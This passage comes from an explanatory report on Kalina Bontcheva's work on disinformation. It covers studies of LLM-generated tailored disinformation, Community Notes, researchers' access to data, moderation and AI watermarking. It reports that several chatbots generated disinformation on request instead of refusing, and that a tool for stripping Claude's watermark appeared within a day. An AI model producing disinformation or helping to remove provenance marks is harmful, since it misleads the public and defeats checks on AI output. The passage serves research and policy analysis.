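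Leite and colleagues then measured how well each article matched its intended reader. Grok-2 scored 91% and GPT-4o 85%, while the smaller open models scored between 41% and 61%. The models adapted articles best to a country and usually worst to a generation. The tailored articles also contained more persuasion techniques, 4.3 on average compared with 3.0.

The results on tailoring are less certain than those on safeguards. People labelled only 424 of the texts, and language models labelled the rest. When two people judged whether a text was tailored, their agreement ranged from slight for Hindi to moderate for Portuguese. The model that judged tailoring scored 0.68 against the final human labels, compared with 0.85 for the model that judged refusals and warnings. The two judging models, Qwen and Gemma, were also among the eight models tested, so they labelled some of their own output.

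The study measured what the models wrote, not whether anyone would believe it. Leite and colleagues cite separate research with human participants, which found that tailoring makes a text more persuasive but that packing it with information can have a larger effect. They also acknowledge that their profiles left out gender, education and income. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities Targeting Groups* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, notes that the earlier study did not examine whether tailoring makes AI-written text harder to detect, and tests this with 16 models in ten languages.

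Cost is unlikely to deter anyone who wants to produce such material. The three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2, generated almost 600,000 of the texts for $2,919, or about half a cent each.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the failure rates are historical. A newer test suggests that some products have improved. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (April 2026) found that Claude and ChatGPT resisted every request for health disinformation, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini remained substantially vulnerable. That test covered only health and used consumer chatbots, so its results are not directly comparable with those of Leite and colleagues. But they do mean that the 2025 study's figure for GPT-4o should not be used to describe ChatGPT today.

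### Community Notes and professional fact-checks

The veraAI tools are designed for people who check information professionally. X instead relies on its users, through Community Notes. Meta announced in early 2025 that it would replace its fact-checking programme with a similar system. On X, approved users write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes. A note appears under the post only if it has at least five ratings and people who usually rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. X infers these differences from past ratings, without asking users about their politics. It locks a note's status after two weeks.

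In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, including Bontcheva, analysed all of the roughly 1.8 million notes available on 1 July 2025. Raters reached agreement on only 11.5% of the notes, including those they agreed were unhelpful. The rest had too few ratings or not enough agreement between different kinds of rater. In about 69% of cases where a post had several notes, the notes conflicted on whether it was misleading.

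The most active 10% of authors wrote 58% of the notes, and the most active 1% wrote 28%. Each month's notes have been spread more evenly among authors since late 2023, as more people have joined.

Posts that received a helpful note got it after 65.7 hours on average. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues compare this with professional fact-checks, which can take up to four days. But the median was only 15.3 hours, which is a better guide to the typical delay because a minority of very slow cases pulled the average up. Fifteen hours may still be too late for a post that spreads widely on its first day.

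Contributors can object that a post needs no note, for example because it expresses an opinion. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues expected posts with such objections to have fewer published notes, but 13.9% had at least one, compared with 4.9% of other posts. They conclude that the community rewards the use of notes for debate, but they also mention that popularity may explain the difference. A single objection was enough to put a post in this group, and a popular post is likely to attract both objections and enough ratings to get a note published. The study did not adjust for popularity.

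*Community Notes* (2025), a study by another team, points out that X releases the notes without the posts they refer to. This makes it difficult to examine which topics the notes cover. The system has also grown quickly. The current version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) counts 2.75 million notes up to 1 June 2026, about a third of which are too recent to be included in the Sheffield study.

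Critics of Community Notes have also suggested that volunteers use more emotional or manipulative language than professionals. Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva (2026), in *Truth with a Twist*, tested this by running Sheffield's persuasion classifier on three collections:

- about 2 million Community Notes
- 681,346 fact-checks in the Database of Known Fakes, by organisations around the world
- 8,522 articles from EUvsDisinfo, which debunks pro-Kremlin disinformation

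The third collection came from a dataset that Leite, Razuvayevskaya, Bontcheva and Scarton had published in 2024 for research on detecting such disinformation.

On average, the notes contained no more persuasion techniques than either professional collection. Of the 23 individual techniques, only four were more common in the notes than in the Database of Known Fakes, but twelve were more common in the notes than in EUvsDisinfo, which has a narrower subject and a stricter format.

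The number of techniques in a note was almost unrelated to how helpful raters found it, with a correlation of 0.039, where 1 is a perfect relationship. Raters did respond to particular techniques, giving lower ratings to notes with patriotic appeals and higher ratings to notes that oversimplified the consequences of something.

This is weak evidence that volunteers write as soberly as professionals. The same classifier scored 24 out of 100 in the assistant, although Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva counted only its more confident predictions. They also counted techniques per text without adjusting for length. A note on X is usually much shorter than a fact-check article, so it has less room for persuasion.

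## What does Bontcheva say should be done about disinformation and AI-generated content?

Since 2017 Bontcheva has argued that researchers need much better access to social media data, and that software should help people judge content instead of removing it automatically. Bontcheva has since also supported stronger rules for platforms, marking of AI-generated content and a large public computing facility. Some of these positions are Bontcheva's own, stated in evidence to Parliament, a blog post, an interview and a conference summary. Others come from jointly written reports, which show that Bontcheva accepted the positions but not who argued for them.

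### Access to platform data

In December 2017, MPs on the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked Bontcheva whether social media companies should adopt methods like PHEME's. She said the companies could use the software for free, and that researchers wanted more co-operation and data in return. The referendum tweets her team studied came from about 1.8 million users. Data on who followed whom could have improved the team's models, but Twitter's limits made it impossible to download this for so many users. The team did not study Facebook.

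For example, once Twitter suspended the 45 suspicious accounts that the team had found with BuzzFeed, the researchers lost access to the accounts' posts and connections. They could no longer study how the accounts had worked together or use them to look for others that Twitter had missed.

When an MP asked what Twitter would gain by helping, Bontcheva mentioned only better information. Samantha Bradshaw of the Oxford Internet Institute, the other witness, said that advertisers do not want to pay to reach fake people. Bradshaw also argued against treating platforms as publishers. Bontcheva gave no view on that question at the hearing.

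In the March 2018 blog post, Bontcheva asked governments to help preserve public posts about important events and to let researchers use them under strict conditions. Deleted posts also make it harder to compare methods. Suppose one group tests a rumour detector on 1,000 tweets, and a year later a second group can retrieve only 700 of them. If the second group's detector scores higher, it may be better, or the missing tweets may have been the difficult ones.

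In a March 2019 interview for the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*, Bontcheva compared removed posts to the old newspapers that libraries keep. Researchers need the posts to establish what false claims circulated, who spread them and possibly why. The proposal covered only key events and disputed topics, such as elections and vaccines.

The main objection to an archive is privacy. In evidence to Parliament, Bontcheva said that at most about 10% of tweets carry map coordinates, but software can use them to predict a person's home location quite accurately. For other users, it can sometimes get a good idea of their location from their profiles and the places they mention. An archive would preserve these clues after the posts were no longer public.

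Bontcheva replied in the interview that giving researchers access to data need not mean publishing it, and that platforms already shared selected data with selected laboratories. She also called for data protection laws that could deal with misuse, including by researchers.

This addresses the fear of publication, but Bontcheva wanted to open the data to all researchers and to journalists, which would increase the number of people who could leak it. The comparison with newspapers is also weaker for posts that people deleted themselves than for posts that a platform removed.

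In *Meet the Future of AI*, a summary of a Brussels conference held on 29 June 2023, Bontcheva wrote that Twitter had ended researchers' free access to its data and that Meta, Reddit and TikTok were also raising barriers. Meanwhile, companies were training AI systems on data scraped from the internet, in ways that university ethics boards would forbid. Bontcheva thought the boards were right, and asked for new ground rules for both companies and researchers. The researchers at the conference planned a joint letter, hoping to obtain data within six months.

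In *Generative AI and Disinformation*, a white paper that Bontcheva edited, Bontcheva, Papadopoulous and colleagues (2024) acknowledged that platforms had begun to offer some data under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. But they objected to Meta's proposed "clean room", a sealed system for analysing data. They wanted to train detection models on platform data and then download the models for use elsewhere.

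Two years later, Bontcheva and six others wrote *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review for the UK's Government Office for Science. Experts consulted for the review said that researchers' access to platform data had deteriorated since 2022–23. X charged very high fees, and Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for analysing public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Researchers in Britain were at a further disadvantage because the UK's Online Safety Act, unlike the EU law, does not require large platforms to give vetted researchers access.

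### Moderation, regulation and free expression

In her blog post, Bontcheva cited the volume of tweets to argue against fully automatic moderation. Before the referendum, the team had processed fewer than 50 relevant tweets a second, while Twitter handled more than 6,000. A program that judged 6,000 tweets a second with 90% accuracy would make 600 mistakes a second, or nearly 52 million a day.

Software could mistakenly leave false posts online or remove genuine ones. Bontcheva considered removing genuine posts worse and called it "censorship through artificial intelligence". She therefore thought people should make the decisions, with help from software. Because her main concern was censorship, a more accurate program alone would not have met her objection. But human reviewers could look at only a tiny share of the posts, so software would still heavily influence which ones they saw.

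The other recommendations in the post were aimed at people and institutions:

- Fact-checkers should share more of their work.
- Schools and other organisations should teach people to recognise bias and false content.
- Political advertising on social media should be transparent.
- Politicians and the press should follow codes of practice, with governments helping to ensure that they do.

The last point followed from the referendum research. The Leave campaign kept using its £350 million claim after Britain's statistics office disputed it two months before the vote, and a major newspaper put a false claim about Turkish immigrants on its front pages. Suspending automated accounts would not have corrected either claim. Codes of practice might have, but someone would have to decide which campaign claims are false. Government involvement is especially risky when the claim criticises the government.

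In the 2019 interview, Bontcheva also proposed cutting the advertising income of fake news sites. Under her proposal, Google and the social platforms would change their algorithms to stop promoting these sites, and the advertising industry would adopt better standards.

Two joint reports covered a wider range of responses. Bontcheva wrote *Automated tackling of disinformation* (2019) for the European Parliament with three members of EU DisinfoLab. She edited *Balancing Act* (2020) with the journalism researcher Julie Posetti for UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. *Balancing Act* sorted eleven types of response into four groups.

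| What the response targets | Examples |
|---|---|
| Disinformation that nobody has yet identified | Fact-checking and investigations |
| The people who produce and spread it | Laws, counter-campaigns and election measures |
| The means of producing and distributing it | Platform moderation, algorithms and cuts to advertising income |
| The audience | Education, ethical standards and credibility labels |

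*Balancing Act* also lists 23 points for assessing whether a response respects freedom of expression. In an invented example, a government orders platforms to delete every post claiming that the Northford bridge has collapsed, until the council has inspected the bridge. Three of the points show what is wrong with this order.

- **Limits on expression.** Any restriction should be narrow, necessary, proportionate and temporary. This one would delete true posts if the bridge had collapsed, and it has no fixed end date.
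- **Journalism.** The order would cover a local reporter's eyewitness account.
- **Independent review.** The order gives nobody outside government the power to check it.

A notice beside the posts with a link to the council's latest information would do much better on all three.

In her 2023 summary, Bontcheva criticised the EU's code of practice on disinformation for relying on self-regulation. Platforms could leave the code or submit uninformative reports without consequences. Researchers had to prove that a platform was doing too little, but were not guaranteed access to the data they needed.

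Baird and colleagues went further and called for laws with independent audits and enforcement. They cited a study that gave five large companies' reports under the EU code an average score of 1.9 out of 3. The reports were weakest on researchers' access to data. The experts they consulted also wanted platforms to use independent measures of quality when ranking posts, and to disclose how much weight they give these measures. Ranking posts this way could reduce the spread of false content without deleting it, but it would give considerable power to whoever supplied the measures.

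### Watermarks, labels and detectors

In the 2023 summary, Bontcheva supported watermarks on AI-generated images and videos but wrote that watermarking was "not a panacea". *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) defines watermarking as embedding information in content to show that AI generated it. Provenance records, visible labels and detectors serve related purposes and fail in different ways.

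| Method | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | The AI system builds a hidden signal into its output, and matching software looks for it. | Editing can destroy the signal, and some systems never add one. |
| Provenance record | A camera or program attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how it was edited. | A screenshot loses the record, and many genuine files never had one. |
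| Visible label | A notice tells people that AI made or altered the content. | People may miss the notice or believe the message anyway. |
| Detector | Software looks for traces that are typical of AI output. | It can miss content from new AI systems and raise false alarms on genuine content. |

Text is especially hard to watermark because a short post has few words in which to hide a signal. In a simplified scheme, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups, and the language model chooses more often from the first. About half the words in ordinary text come from that group, compared with what might be 70% in watermarked text.

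In a 200-word article, that means 140 words instead of about 100, which would happen by chance less than once in a million articles. In a 20-word post, it means 14 instead of about 10, and about 6% of ordinary posts would reach 14 by chance. Rewriting the text also weakens the signal, because the person rewriting it chooses new words without the key.

Watermarks on text have only recently come into wide use. According to CEPA, an American policy institute, Anthropic and Google add them to the output of Claude and Gemini, while OpenAI is testing them for ChatGPT. A free tool for removing Claude's watermark appeared within 24 hours, as the consultancy MIDiA Research reported in *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?*

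Detectors do not need the AI company's co-operation, but the 2024 white paper found many weaknesses in them. Most could not recognise images from several recent systems, such as Adobe Firefly. Heavy compression and new file formats made them less reliable. Text detectors did well on long articles but much worse on social media posts, and most had been trained and tested only on English. These results describe early 2024, and both generators and detectors have changed a great deal since then.

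Bontcheva and colleagues were particularly worried about false alarms from detectors, because these help people dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Pro-Kremlin accounts had already claimed that an official photograph of Bulgaria's prime minister at the European Parliament was fake. A detector that wrongly flagged the photograph would have seemed to confirm their claim.

In the 2026 review for the UK government, Baird and colleagues found good evidence that visibly labelling a claim as false reduces belief in it, especially when the label includes an explanation. They were less confident about labels that only identify content as AI-generated. For example, if an AI-generated video showed the Northford bridge falling into the river, viewers would learn from such a label that the video was artificial, but not whether the bridge was still standing.

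AI labels, even if applied perfectly, would also miss most false content, because most of it is not AI-generated. In European fact-checking data, AI-generated material made up 16% of false and misleading content in December 2025, the highest share recorded.

Bontcheva has since helped turn the idea of marking into practical rules. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice on AI-generated content, and Bontcheva chaired the working group on marking and detection. Anja Bechmann chaired the other group, which dealt with the duties of those who use AI systems to produce content. Bontcheva's group first met on 17 November 2025 to discuss which techniques were feasible and effective (European Commission, *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice*, 2025). Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues published the final version, *Code of Practice on Transparency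 of AI-Generated Content*, in June 2026.

The EU AI Act's labelling rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must mark AI output in a form that software can read. Users of AI systems must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The code is voluntary and explains how to meet these duties, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) by the IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator.

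Bontcheva's 2023 criticism of voluntary codes applies only partly to this one, because a company that refuses to sign must still obey the law. The code is weak evidence of her personal views, since six chairs and vice-chairs wrote it after consulting AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. The European Commission expects the code to need regular updates as the technology changes.

### A "CERN" for AI research

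Bontcheva's most ambitious proposal is a shared European computing facility for AI research. It would be modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together because none could easily afford its equipment alone. She proposed it in the 2023 conference summary, and it appeared again, in more urgent terms, in the white paper the following year.

The main reason was the gap in resources. Companies were investing billions in large language models, while European and national funders could barely afford tens of millions for a few disinformation projects. Training such models takes hundreds of powerful processors, which researchers in smaller countries such as Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia find especially hard to obtain. Companies also concentrated on English, while Europe needed tools in many languages.

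The way funders distributed the money widened the gap. Research groups competed for short projects, worked separately and sometimes duplicated one another's efforts. The four EU projects behind the 2023 conference, for example, had each spent time collecting and cleaning data from platforms such as Telegram, TikTok and YouTube. Bontcheva wanted open-source tools for these tasks alongside the computers, so that researchers could spend more time on the AI itself. The white paper also called for EU money to label training data in many languages.

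Bontcheva justified the facility by citing the damage AI could do to society, and the examples were about disinformation. The 2017 evidence, 2018 blog post, 2019 interview and 2023 summary do not mention loss of human control over AI or human extinction, so they don't show what Bontcheva thinks about either.

The EU has since built part of what Bontcheva asked for. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI Factories", centres that give researchers and companies shared access to supercomputers for AI, including sites in Bulgaria and Romania. However, the centres are spread across many countries and do not solve the problem of access to platform data. In May 2026, Baird and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed a shared system for monitoring false content across platforms and languages. They also asked for a database of false stories circulating in the UK, updated monthly.
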